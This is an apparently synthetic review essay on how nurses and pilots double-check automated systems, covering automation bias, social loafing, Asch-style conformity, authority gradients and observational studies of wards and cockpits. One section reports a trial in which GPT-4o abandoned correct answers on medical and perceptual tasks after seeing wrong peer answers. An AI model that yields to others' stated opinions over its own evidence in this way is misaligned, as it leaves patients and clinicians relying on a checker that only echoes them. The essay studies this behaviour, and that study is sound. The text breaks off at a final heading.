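More advanced infusion pumps do not necessarily help nurses catch errors. Trbovich, Pinkney and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology on nurse medication*, compared a traditional pump, a smart pump and a smart pump with a barcode reader on a simulated ward. Nurses corrected 60% of wrong-drug errors, and the type of pump made no difference. A barcode reader should be well suited to catching a wrong drug, but a hospital that buys one still has to check whether its nurses catch more errors with it.

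### Pilots who felt accountable

Working pilots also make omission and commission errors. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automated systems created opportunities for both. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials.

Mosier and colleagues varied how much the pilots would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other information. They were also less likely to make errors.

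This finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that an airline could get its pilots to check more by making them feel accountable. The researchers could assign pilots to conditions, but they couldn't assign how accountable each pilot felt. Conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. Suppose half of all pilots are conscientious and check 90% of what they should, while the others check 50%. Suppose also that 80% of the conscientious pilots say they feel accountable, but only 20% of the others do. The pilots who say they feel accountable will then check 82% on average and the rest 58%, even if the feeling has no effect. Checking could also cause the feeling, since a pilot who has checked carefully may feel more responsible for the result.

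The researchers also found this pattern in an analysis after the main experiment. If they examined several attitudes, one might have appeared to matter by chance. The randomised comparison is better evidence of what an employer can achieve by demanding accountability, and it showed no clear benefit. That doesn't prove such demands are useless, because professional pilots who know that researchers are watching may feel accountable whatever they are told, so the two conditions may not have differed much in practice.

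In the Berlin experiments, which seem to show the opposite, people who expected feedback on their own performance checked more than those who expected only a team result. But those participants had a partner who could do the checking for them, and individual feedback meant they could no longer hide a lack of effort in the team's score. Accountability may help mainly when people could otherwise loaf unnoticed. If so, it would reduce loafing but not overreliance on a machine.

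Pilots in the 1998 study also tended to remember seeing expected information that had not been there. A pilot who has followed a false warning may therefore report, honestly but wrongly, that another instrument confirmed it. A second pilot would do better to look at the instrument herself than to ask "What did you compare it with?"

Mosier, Skitka and two other researchers studied professional two-person crews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). Crews also made automation bias errors, and having a second pilot did not clearly protect against them. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, two aviation studies compared how many autopilot failures two-person teams and individuals detected, and neither found that teams did better. Researchers in both studies suggested loafing as the reason, but this was speculation.

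The experienced nurses did benefit from a partner. The task may explain the difference. A nurse doing a double-check knows which medicine to check and when, while an autopilot can fail at any moment in a long flight. Two pilots looking at the same screens may also miss the same problems. Airlines could make a pilot's task more like the nurse's by having the second pilot compare the autopilot's behaviour with another instrument at set times.

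### Specific items, independence and experience

Of the ways hospitals can improve a double-check, naming the exact items to compare has the best evidence. White and colleagues had the same nurses use two checklists, one with an added item about the armband. The nurses caught many more of the errors that item addressed when it was on the list, but they still missed one wrong patient in five. They did not get better at finding errors the list didn't describe.

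The evidence for independence is more indirect. The 2026 trial compared independent double-checks with single checks, so it could not separate the effect of independence from the effect of having a second person. White and colleagues tried to increase independence, but this made no detectable difference. A better test would pair all the nurses and randomize whether the second nurse hears the first one's answer before checking. If nurses who heard the answer found as many errors as those who didn't, hospitals could stop spending time on keeping nurses apart.

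Experience made a large difference in the 2026 trial, so a hospital deciding who should check might pair each early-career nurse with an experienced one. But the early-career nurses were the ones who took less care when they knew a colleague would check after them, and they might take even less if that colleague had twenty years' experience. A hospital that tries this pairing should record what the junior nurse finds before the senior one looks.

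## Experiments on pressure and reassurance from colleagues

The Berlin researchers did not let partners talk, but other researchers have varied what a colleague says or does. The most relevant case here is an operator who is about to check a machine when a colleague tells her it is fine. The two classic experiments on this kind of influence did not involve automation.

### Calm companions in a smoky room

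Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in a room that began to fill with smoke. Some students were alone, while others had companions who were secretly working for the researchers and ignored the smoke. Students with these companions were less likely to report the smoke.

Smoke in a room might come from a fire or a faulty heater. A student who isn't sure can look at the other people in the room and conclude from their calm that the smoke is harmless. That is sensible if they would have reacted to a real fire, but not if each of them is also unsure and hiding it while waiting to see what everyone else does.

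The same thing can happen when an alarm sounds on a ward. Suppose one alarm in ten signals a real fault, and a colleague who hears an alarm carries on working 95% of the time if it is false and 50% of the time if it is real. When he carries on, the chance of a real fault falls from 10% to about 5.5%. A nurse who sees him and two other colleagues carry on can't tell from that alone whether each judged the alarm independently. If they did, with the same accuracy, the chance falls to about 1.6%. If the other two carried on only because he did, they add no information and the chance is still about 5.5%.

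Calm companions can also make a person afraid of looking foolish. Psychologists distinguish this fear from treating other people's behaviour as evidence. In the usual terms, given in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), informational conformity means going along with others because they are more likely to be right, and normative conformity means going along with them to gain acceptance or avoid a social cost. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving each student a way to report smoke that the companions cannot see. A student who used it would have been worried about looking foolish, while one who didn't would probably have believed that nothing was wrong.

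The smoke experiment resembles a control room where an alarm sounds and the rest of the shift keeps talking. But nobody had given the students the job of watching for smoke, and an operator who has that job should be harder to deter. The students' companions also said nothing, whereas a colleague who says "it's fine" is claiming to know, which may influence the operator more than silence would.

### A wrong answer from everyone else

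In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) used a task with obvious answers. He showed a group of male college students a line and asked them to say aloud which of three other lines matched its length. All but one of the students were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. The remaining student nearly always answered second to last, after hearing almost everyone else.

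Asch tested 123 students in this way. On average, they gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the 12 comparisons, while 37 students who wrote down their answers privately were wrong on 0.7%. Of the 123, 29 never gave a wrong answer and 35 did so at least eight times, including six who did so all 12 times.

Textbooks have tended to leave out the students' resistance to the group. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a comparison in which 16 textbooks mentioned the three-quarters of students who went along with the group at least once, but none mentioned the 95% who defied it at least once. On average, students gave the right answer about 63% of the time. This average is a more useful guide for an airline than either of the other figures, because a first officer may get only one chance to object.

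People may be most likely to resist a group's wrong answer the first time they hear it. In Asch's experiment, 21 students went along with the group's first wrong answer, and 43 did so when the same lines and the same wrong answer were repeated. Only one other comparison showed a substantial rise on repetition, and Asch was cautious about saying that the pressure grew over time. Still, a nurse who has objected once without effect may find it harder to object again.

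According to The Psychologist, many of the students told Asch afterwards that they had been certain the group was wrong and had agreed out of awkwardness, which would be normative conformity. But Asch's interviewers explained the trick during the interview, and a student who has just learned that he was fooled has an obvious reason to say he knew all along. Some of the students who agreed with the group may really have doubted their eyes.

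It is unclear whether familiar colleagues exert more pressure than strangers. At one of the three colleges where Asch ran his experiments, the other group members were often the student's acquaintances, and sometimes his friends. Students there made errors on 33.4% of the comparisons, against 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two colleges, but the differences were not statistically significant. The result puzzled Asch, because these students would have to face their friends again and seemed to feel the conflict most deeply. But that college also taught its students to value independence, which may have cancelled the effect of friendship.

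The student in Asch's experiment has already checked, because the lines are in front of him. He is like a nurse who has seen that the infusion bag is still full while her colleagues say the infusion is running normally. The experiment is therefore good evidence about speaking up after a check, but it doesn't show whether a colleague's assurance would have stopped the nurse from looking at the bag.

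### When the colleague is senior

Asch studied groups of equals, but most crews include people of different ranks. In a randomised trial published in 2014, Salazar and colleagues had a senior surgeon act in either an encouraging or a discouraging way towards trainees. Trainees were more willing to challenge a mistake when the surgeon had been encouraging. Randomisation matters here because confident trainees might otherwise choose to work with friendly surgeons. The surgeon outranked the trainees in both groups, so the difference came from his manner and not from rank alone, and hospitals can ask senior staff to change their manner.

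The trial tested whether people would challenge a mistake, which they can do only if they have noticed it. A discouraging senior might also make a trainee less willing to check a monitor, particularly if the senior has just read it. This would be separate from any effect on speaking up.

Some designers hope that software can raise the objections that junior staff keep to themselves. A human devil's advocate, who argues against the majority on purpose, risks annoying the rest of the group. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, gave this role to an AI system. They formed 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and told participants that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a quarter of the maximum payment. Each group discussed which employee to promote and which company to hire. In one of the two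 discussions, the AI system posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

Both juniors and seniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when the AI system took part, but juniors did not feel significantly safer about expressing themselves. On a scale of 1 to 7, juniors' average rating for psychological safety was 3.67 without the AI system and 4.08 with it, compared with 5.94 and 6.17 for seniors. The statistical model estimates a gain of only 0.14 for juniors, with a 95% range from a loss of about 0.4 to a gain of about 0.7. Even a gain of 0.7 would close less than a third of the 2.3-point gap between juniors and seniors.

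Lee and colleagues studied groups choosing between options with different merits, not groups checking for a fault. An automatic objection might still help a crew if it prompted a specific comparison, such as the fluid in the bag against the prescription. The junior would then have a reason to look at the bag that didn't depend on her own courage. A system that objected every few minutes, whether or not anything was wrong, would probably be no more effective than Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which made no significant difference to errors.

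### A peer's opinion of the AI's answer

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, paid online workers to decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model gave its answer for each review and was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw the answer of another worker, who had judged the same review without seeing the AI's.

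Participants who saw a peer's answer followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. These effects roughly cancelled out, so participants' accuracy did not change significantly. The peers varied in how often they agreed with the AI, from 77% of reviews in one group to 30% in another, and participants followed the AI least when they saw the peers who disagreed with it most. Those peers were less accurate than the AI. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, so a peer who agreed with it on only six could have been right on at most 11.

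The result for peers who agreed with the AI is more interesting for a crew. The table converts the published regression into the chance that a typical participant followed the AI on a typical review. It uses the peers who agreed with the AI most often.

| What the participant saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 87% | 79% |
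| A peer who agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| A peer who disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A peer's agreement did not make people rely on the AI more. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a peer make the same mistake relied on the AI less than people who saw no peer. Lu and colleagues call this finding surprising, and it came from an exploratory analysis that they had not planned in detail beforehand.

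A colleague who backs the machine may still do harm. Participants who saw a peer agree with the AI on one review had usually seen peers disagree with it on others, which would have taught them that the AI could be wrong. People whose colleague always says the machine is fine would not learn this from him. The peer in the experiment was also an anonymous worker giving his own opinion of a film review. He did not claim to have checked the AI, and participants had no reason to worry about offending him.

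Participants also seem to have done little checking that a colleague could discourage. To verify the AI's answer, they had to read a review of 280 to 300 words, but half of them finished the entire experiment in under three minutes, or less than nine seconds a review. Few people can read that fast, so many participants must have skimmed the reviews and combined a quick impression with the answers shown beside them. Participants took longer when they saw peers who often disagreed with the AI. The disagreement may have prompted some of them to read more carefully, or they may have spent the extra time deciding whom to believe.

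In a second experiment, with 516 people, telling some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model instead of a peer made no detectable difference to how much they relied on the first AI. In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a peer's answer only if they asked for it. Those who asked at least once, and whose peers usually agreed with the AI, followed wrong answers less often than comparable people who never saw a second opinion, without rejecting right answers more often. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't in ways that are hard to match, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would give. But it fits the advice to use double-checks selectively, because people seem to have some idea of when they need one.

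### Unanimous advice and one dissenter

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond when several AI advisers agree. They recruited 348 participants through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind, either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They first made a prediction, then read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Every adviser was right 70% of the time.

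Participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, so the researchers could identify those who started with the right answer and abandoned it. The table shows the results when there were three advisers and most of them disagreed with the participant.

| Prediction | Kept a right answer against three wrong advisers | Kept a right answer against two wrong advisers, with one dissenting | Switched to the right answer of three advisers | Switched to the right answer of two advisers, with one dissenting |
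|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

People were much more likely to keep their answer when one adviser supported it, whether it was right or wrong. When participants initially disagreed with the majority of advisers, their final accuracy was slightly higher on all three tasks if the advisers were unanimous, but the difference was statistically significant only for income.

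Following a unanimous panel is often sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they are right about 93% of the time when they all agree, but when they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The researchers trained these advisers on the same 500 cases, so their mistakes were not fully independent. Their agreement therefore deserved somewhat less weight, but participants had no easy way to know how much less.

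The dissenter may not account for the whole difference. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, whether the advisers agreed depended on the case rather than on random assignment, and three advisers are more likely to agree on a case that looks clear. A case on which all three are wrong probably looks clear but is misleading, so a participant who got it right may have been guessing and had little reason to keep that answer. With five advisers, a single dissenter had no statistically significant effect on how often people kept a right answer. Isolating the dissenter's effect would require showing the same case to different people with and without a dissenter.

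Participants reported little pressure from the advisers, rating it between 1.0 and 1.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the advisers names, human faces and a conversational style made no significant difference to how often people followed them. Participants therefore probably followed the advisers mostly because they treated their advice as evidence. Human colleagues can also create pressure to conform, because they will remember who doubted them. A unanimous crew might therefore be harder to resist than a unanimous panel of AI systems, although this experiment did not compare the two.

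Real crews can also check the answer, which these participants couldn't do. Someone predicting a stranger's income from a short profile can only decide whose opinion to trust. If two nurses think a pump is running correctly and a third isn't sure, they can measure the fluid, so a dissenter is more useful to a crew as a reason to check than as a vote.

### How colleagues judge a doctor who uses AI

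People may also check less, or hide what they have checked, because they expect colleagues to think less of them. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues randomly assigned 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals to read one of three versions of a story about a doctor who prescribes a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The doctor's recommendation was the same in each version.

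| The doctor in the story | Competence (1 to 7) | Clinical skills (1 to 7) | Patient's healthcare experience (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 5.99 | 5.93 | 4.48 |
| Used generative AI to verify the decision | 4.94 | 4.99 | 3.72 |
| Used generative AI as the main tool for deciding | 3.71 | 3.79 | 3.08 |

Clinicians rated the doctor's competence 2.28 points lower when the doctor relied on AI. Describing the AI as an extra level of verification reversed a little over half of that drop. The clinicians still saw some value in AI, rating it on average slightly above the middle of the scale for helping to make a doctor's assessment accurate. They seem to have given the AI some of the credit they would otherwise have given the doctor.

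"Verify" here means that the AI checked the doctor. Yang and colleagues did not test the opposite case, in which a doctor checks the AI's recommendation against the patient's records or a treatment guideline, though this is closer to how a pilot or nurse would verify. Colleagues might admire such a doctor for being careful, or think less of her for consulting the AI at all. Adding this case as a fourth version of the story would settle the question with little extra work.

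The penalty matters for double-checks because it gives doctors a reason to conceal their use of AI. Suppose a doctor consults an AI system about a dose, then asks a colleague for a second opinion without mentioning it. The colleague privately consults the same system, gets the same wrong answer and agrees. They appear to have reached the same conclusion independently, but both relied on the same system and neither knows it. If the first doctor had said where her answer came from, the colleague could have used a different source. Concealment would also prevent the remedy that worked best in Biswas's simulation, letting colleagues see each other verify the AI's answers.

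A doctor who wants to protect her reputation also has an incentive to say that she used AI only to check her own decision. A hospital that asks staff how they use AI may therefore hear about more checking than takes place. It would do better to ask doctors to record their decisions before they open the AI system, which would make the claim true and preserve an independent answer to compare with the AI's.

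Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who asked for advice seemed less competent to others, even when the advice improved their decisions. If that applies to checks, a nurse who says "could you look at this pump with me?" risks looking less competent each time. Requiring the second check would remove most of that risk, because asking would no longer reveal anything about her confidence. At least for junior staff, this is a benefit of mandatory double-checks that would not show up in a count of detected errors.

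The ratings come from a single imaginary case in routine diabetes care, where readers may have felt that a competent doctor should need no help. The penalty might be smaller for a rare disease. Of the roughly 4,000 clinicians invited, 276 completed the survey, and they may have had stronger views than most. They answered in August and September 2024, and attitudes may have softened since as more doctors use AI.

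### An AI system as the second checker

A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, including other people's answers, so pressure from senior staff could affect it even though it has no career to protect. Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues adapted Asch's design to test OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*. They asked it to compare circles, identify brain tumours and make psychiatric assessments from children's drawings. Some prompts included answers attributed to peers. The table shows how often the model was right in ten trials of each kind.

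| Task | No peer answers | A mixture of right and wrong peer answers | Five wrong peer answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing circles | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Identifying brain tumours | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Assessing children's drawings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model answered correctly every time without peers, so it could do all three tasks. Five wrong answers from peers reduced its accuracy on every task, and its accuracy on the drawings fell to zero.

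The smaller differences are less certain. Hadar Shoval and colleagues write that every difference between the conditions with and without pressure was statistically significant, but the mixed answers did not change the results for tumours. With ten trials of each kind, a drop from ten right answers to eight could easily be due to chance. The claim that conformity rises with uncertainty rests on three tasks that differ in many other ways. The mixed answers also caused more errors on the circles, supposedly the most certain task, than on the tumours. GPT-4o is also an old model, so a hospital that plans to use an AI system as a second checker should test the one it intends to buy.

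An AI check is much easier to keep independent than a human one. A nurse who has heard "this is five units of insulin" can't forget it, but a hospital can give an AI system the original order and the pump settings without the first nurse's conclusion. The hospital can also run the same check twice, with and without the staff's opinions. If the answers differ, the opinions have changed the result, and somebody should look at the pump. A human checker can't be tested this way on a single case. However, keeping opinions out of the prompt doesn't remove blind spots that the staff and the model share, such as those from a misleading guideline both have learned from.

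### A colleague who vouches for the machine

None of these experiments measured how often operators checked a machine after a colleague said it was working properly. The claim that such an assurance reduces checking is therefore an inference from studies of similar situations, though a reasonable one. Calm companions made people less likely to report smoke, unanimous advisers persuaded people to abandon right answers, and participants in Berlin cross-checked a system less when they merely believed a partner was also supervising it. The main evidence against the inference comes from the film-review experiment, in which peers agreed with the AI, but those peers were strangers who never vouched for it.

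The size of the effect is harder to infer, because these experiments measured different things. The 36.8% error rate in Asch's experiment, for instance, is how often people misreported an obvious fact in public. It doesn't predict how many pilots would skip checking the standby instruments after a captain said the display was fine.

A direct test could use the Berlin chemical-plant task and pair each participant with an actor who shares responsibility for the automated system, so that social loafing would affect all the groups. In one group, the actor would say nothing about the system. In a second, he would say after ten minutes, "I've been watching it and it's fine." In a third, he would say which readings he had compared and when. The system would later fail, and the researchers would count both the cross-checks participants made and the failures they caught.

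Comparing the last two groups would show whether people treat an assurance as evidence. If they do, they should cut back on checking more when the actor names the readings, and should resume checking once his information is out of date. If they cut back equally in both groups, they may be responding to his confidence or to a wish not to seem distrustful. The researchers could separate those explanations by letting half the participants check on a screen that the actor can't see. More checking in private would show that people had held back because they worried about what he would think.

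The experiment would have to be larger than most monitoring experiments. If 60% of participants would catch a failure without the assurance and 45% with it, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting each person's cross-checks over many trials would probably require fewer participants, but it would miss cases where people check but don't notice the failure.

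## Observation of crews and wards at work

Observers on wards and in cockpits hardly ever see a machine fail, because they watch whatever happens while people work. Researchers who plant an error or hire an actor choose what people will face.

### 5,140 doses in a children's hospital

Between April and September 2016, seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. The policy included a flow chart showing what each of the two nurses had to do.

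| What the nurses did | Doses that required an independent double-check | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always brought in a second person, but the two people almost never checked independently. Some of the nurses may not have read or fully understood the policy. Being watched would normally encourage them to follow it, so independent checks were probably at least as rare when no observer was present.

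The observers classed a check as primed if one nurse gave the other a detail at even one step. They therefore grouped checks where a nurse mentioned only the drug's name with checks where a nurse announced the whole answer, so the study can't show whether a little priming does less harm than a lot.

The observers recorded what each child received, without seeing the medication chart. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked the dose then looked for errors by comparing this record with the chart, the manufacturer's instructions and hospital policy. If the second nurse caught a mistake in time, the child got the right dose and the reviewer counted no error.

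Doses with a full double-check had 72 errors per 100, and doses without one had 71. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95% range of 0.65 to 1.21, where 1 would mean no difference. If 71% of doses contain an error without a full double-check, that range corresponds to about 61% to 75% with a full double-check. The study found no benefit, but it could have missed a modest one. Its comparison group was also small and unusual, consisting of the 231 doses for which somebody had skipped all or part of a required check.

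The error rates are high partly because the reviewer counted any departure from the order, the instructions or the policy, except in timing. A second nurse may have had no chance to catch some of these errors. For example, a wrong infusion rate counted as an error, but the researchers' summary of what she had to check does not mention the rate.

These results provide almost no evidence about independent checks, because the researchers had so few that they combined them with the primed ones. A separate analysis would also have been imprecise. If 26 of the 36 independently checked doses had contained an error, the 95% range for the error rate would have run from about 56% to 84%. The 2026 nurse trial filled part of this gap by asking nurses to check independently on a mock ward.

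Each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time the first nurse spent finding her. The researchers estimated that required checks used about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital and cost A$2.7 million a year. Nurses were more likely to double-check at weekends and less likely to when they used an electronic chart, possibly because the second nurse had to log on to the computer. Both patterns suggest that convenience affected whether nurses did a required check.

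A cancer centre in Singapore stopped requiring double-checks after it tried and failed to make them independent. Staff then reported four errors a year, down from six to eight. But incident reports include only the errors that somebody notices, and staff may have noticed fewer because they did fewer second checks.

### Checks that nurses chose to make

The Sydney policy left double-checking optional for the other 1,577 doses, which included creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Nurses double-checked 416 of them. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the rest (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, range 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so priming alone cannot explain why the required checks showed no benefit.

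One explanation is that a nurse who asks for a check has a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something definite to look for. A required check is one of many that day and may become a ritual. The difference came mainly from errors in the dose, which occurred in 17.3 of every 100 double-checked doses and 29.0 of every 100 others. A nurse who isn't sure of her arithmetic might well ask somebody to check it.

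The nurses who asked for a double-check may also have differed from those who didn't. Suppose half of the nurses are careful, make errors in 25% of doses and ask for a check on 40%, while the other half are hasty, make errors in 45% and ask for a check on 12%. Nurses would then double-check 26% of doses, as they did in Sydney. Even if the second nurse never caught an error, there would be about 30 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 37 per 100 others, almost exactly what the researchers found. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics, but observers can record a nurse's experience much more easily than her conscientiousness.

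Selection could also hide part of a real benefit. Nurses with less than two years' clinical experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, and they may have asked about the doses they found hardest. Without a check, those doses would have contained more errors than average. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, which may itself reduce errors. The odds ratio could therefore understate or overstate the true effect.

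If the checks caused the whole difference, they prevented eight errors per 100 doses, and the second nurse spent 70 to 80 minutes checking for each error prevented. That would be less than the many hours per error estimated from the 2026 trial for a ward where errors are rare. However, the optional group contained the medicines that the hospital considered least dangerous.

### The 2019 review and ISMP's reply

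Before the Sydney results appeared, the review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* had found insufficient evidence that double-checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. Ten of its 13 studies were observational. Of the three studies it rated as good, one linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy.

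The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019) disputed this reading. ISMP counted two good studies in favour of double-checks, the simulation by Douglass and colleagues and a Finnish study in which observers watched 32 nurses give 1,058 doses. In the Finnish study, double-checking was associated with 56% lower odds of an error. ISMP described both as studies of independent checks, but the Sydney researchers reported that the Finnish study had not defined double-checking.

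ISMP also argued that all seven studies comparing error rates found fewer errors with a double-check. Some of those differences were small enough to be due to chance. Still, if double-checks made no difference and each study was equally likely to come out either way, all seven would favour them only once in 128 times. The agreement is therefore some evidence that double-checks reduce errors, although a common bias could also produce it. For example, careful nurses might double-check more in every hospital, or journals might prefer to publish favourable results.

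A better argument is that more than half of the studies tested double-checks on all kinds of medicine, while ISMP recommends them only for a few high-risk drugs and tasks. Only two studies tested a selective policy. This is a good reason not to treat the review as a case against selective checks, but it does not show that they work.

The Sydney results only partly support ISMP. They suggest that selective checks may help, but the apparent benefit was among low-risk medicines, and the nurses chose what to check. This supports letting nurses ask for a check when in doubt more than it supports checking a fixed list of dangerous drugs.

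### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, applied a similar method to pilots. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 normal flights at three airlines from the jumpseat, a spare seat in the cockpit. He tried to record every departure from the airline's procedures, however small, and whether either pilot caught it.

The observer recorded 899 deviations, or about 15 a flight. Crews had many opportunities to deviate. One airline's checklists alone had 197 items, and a crew could get each one wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman think that crews deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities. They avoid the word "error" because some deviations may have been the right response to the circumstances.

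| Type of deviation | Number | Share that the crew caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, navigating and setting up the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |

More than half of the monitoring deviations were late or missing callouts, and most of these involved the "1,000 feet to go" call, which a pilot has to make as the aircraft approaches the height at which it should level out. An automatic chime sounds at about the same point. Berman counted the call as late if it came after the chime, because it then no longer provided a warning independent of the aircraft's own system. The autopilot levelled the aircraft correctly anyway, so the pilots had little reason to notice that they had lost a check that could catch a wrongly entered height.

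In another 113 cases, a pilot left out a required verification. One captain was distracted by conversation and didn't confirm the new altitude the first officer had set. On another flight, both pilots reset their altimeters but neither compared them. Crews caught only one of these 113 omissions, but they caught 25 of 33 failures to coordinate with air traffic control, perhaps because the consequences were more obvious. A skipped verification usually changes nothing that anyone can see or hear, and in practice hardly anyone checks whether the pilot monitoring is checking the pilot flying.

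Pilots also gave checklist responses that they had not properly verified. In 43 cases, a pilot answered without looking, answered before looking, or reported a wrong setting as correct. One captain replied "On" when an air supply was off. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking, so he would have missed a pilot who faced the right panel but looked at something else. He may also have wrongly counted some who checked with a sideways glance.

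In the 31 flights that the researchers examined for consequences, 89% of deviations had no discernible outcome except a slightly weaker safeguard. Another 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed, and 2% led to further deviations. More seriously, pilots left out required callouts on 11 unstable landing approaches. Eight of those approaches were still unstable past the last point at which the crew should have accepted instability.

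Crews caught or discussed 18% of all deviations. Dismukes and Berman compare this with 36% of errors in an earlier set of observed flights and 63% in a flight simulator. They suspect their figure is lower partly because Berman recorded very minor lapses. They also note that a simulator doesn't fully reproduce the pressures of an airline flight, which is a reason to expect crews to catch fewer errors at work than in simulation trials.

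Sixty flights are enough to study routine checks but far too few to study how crews respond to a dangerous failure. If an autopilot failed dangerously once in 10,000 flights, an observer would have to watch nearly 7,000 flights to have an even chance of seeing a failure.

### Who corrects whom

Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers in the same role caught 12.1%. An authority gradient would produce this pattern. If first officers noticed the same share of deviations as captains caught, they must have kept quiet about more than half of them.

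But first officers may have noticed fewer deviations. Captains usually have more experience, and they may choose to fly in bad weather, which leaves the first officer monitoring when both pilots are busy. Berman could hear when a pilot spoke up, but he couldn't tell whether a silent first officer had seen the deviation.

Silence can also be sensible. Dismukes and Berman point out that a first officer who keeps mentioning trivial lapses may create a tense cockpit, and that a captain who does so may discourage open communication. But pilots can't always tell at the time which lapses are trivial.

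Crews flying together for the first time made substantially more deviations than other crews. This is some evidence against the idea that familiar partners grow careless because they trust each other, although familiarity could improve coordination while weakening checking.

The pilots knew Berman was watching. He asked each crew for permission, and most of the flights were part of a safety audit. His presence may have affected how carefully the pilots flew and which of them did the flying. Captains flew 37 of the 60 flights, although pilots commonly take turns, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Dismukes and Berman suggest that some captains may have chosen to fly when they learned they would be observed.

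### Keeping track of the autopilot

Some Boeing aircraft briefly show a green box around the new mode on the flight mode annunciator when the autopilot changes mode. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research indicating that pilots miss 30% to 40% of these changes. Pilots describe their own habits more favourably. In *By the Book*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 276 American airline pilots, and 54% said they deliberately checked the mode at least 86% of the time after an event such as a runway change made them reprogram the flight computer. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a pilot may check after her own entries and still miss changes that the autopilot makes by itself.

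Dismukes and Berman cite a simulator study in which researchers tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight with difficult automation events. The pilots often failed to detect mode changes, and they looked at basic flight information much more than at the mode display. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves, and sometimes looked at a new mode without working out what it would make the aircraft do. This last failure resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" in the life-support experiment, except that a pilot may read the mode correctly and still not understand it.

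The FAA's *Recommendation 16-3* reports that observers on normal flights confirmed airlines' reports that busy crews miss mode callouts, and found that crews sometimes left them out on purpose. Some crews kept track of the autopilot in their own ways, which varied a good deal and did not follow company procedure. In another eye-tracking experiment, crews used various strategies and relied little on the mode display.

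These findings support an argument that counting callouts is a poor way to measure what pilots know. A pilot who has just selected a descent expects a certain mode, and can tell from the falling altitude and the engine power that the aircraft is descending. She may know what the autopilot is doing without looking at the mode display or making a callout.

The argument is a good objection to scoring crews on their callouts, but it does not show that the crews' own methods are adequate. A pilot who knows which button she pressed knows what she wanted the autopilot to do, but she can't tell from that what it is doing. The aircraft's behaviour is better evidence, but it may come late, because two modes can produce the same descent for several minutes and differ only when the aircraft reaches the height at which it should level out. She could see the difference earlier by looking at the mode display.

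A callout also informs the other pilot. If both pilots track the autopilot silently, neither knows whether the other has noticed a change, and an instructor watching them can't tell either. The FAA's advisory committee therefore describes a mixed approach, in which crews might point to an expected mode or verify it silently, and save spoken callouts for unexpected changes and critical moments such as abandoning a landing. This would reduce the burden on busy pilots, but it depends on their noticing that a change is unexpected.

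*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* recommends adding other measures, such as pilots' own reports or their control inputs, because better eye-tracking alone will not show how much pilots know. A researcher could pause a simulator, ask both pilots which mode is active and what the aircraft will do next, and compare their answers with what they had looked at and said.

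### When both pilots look away

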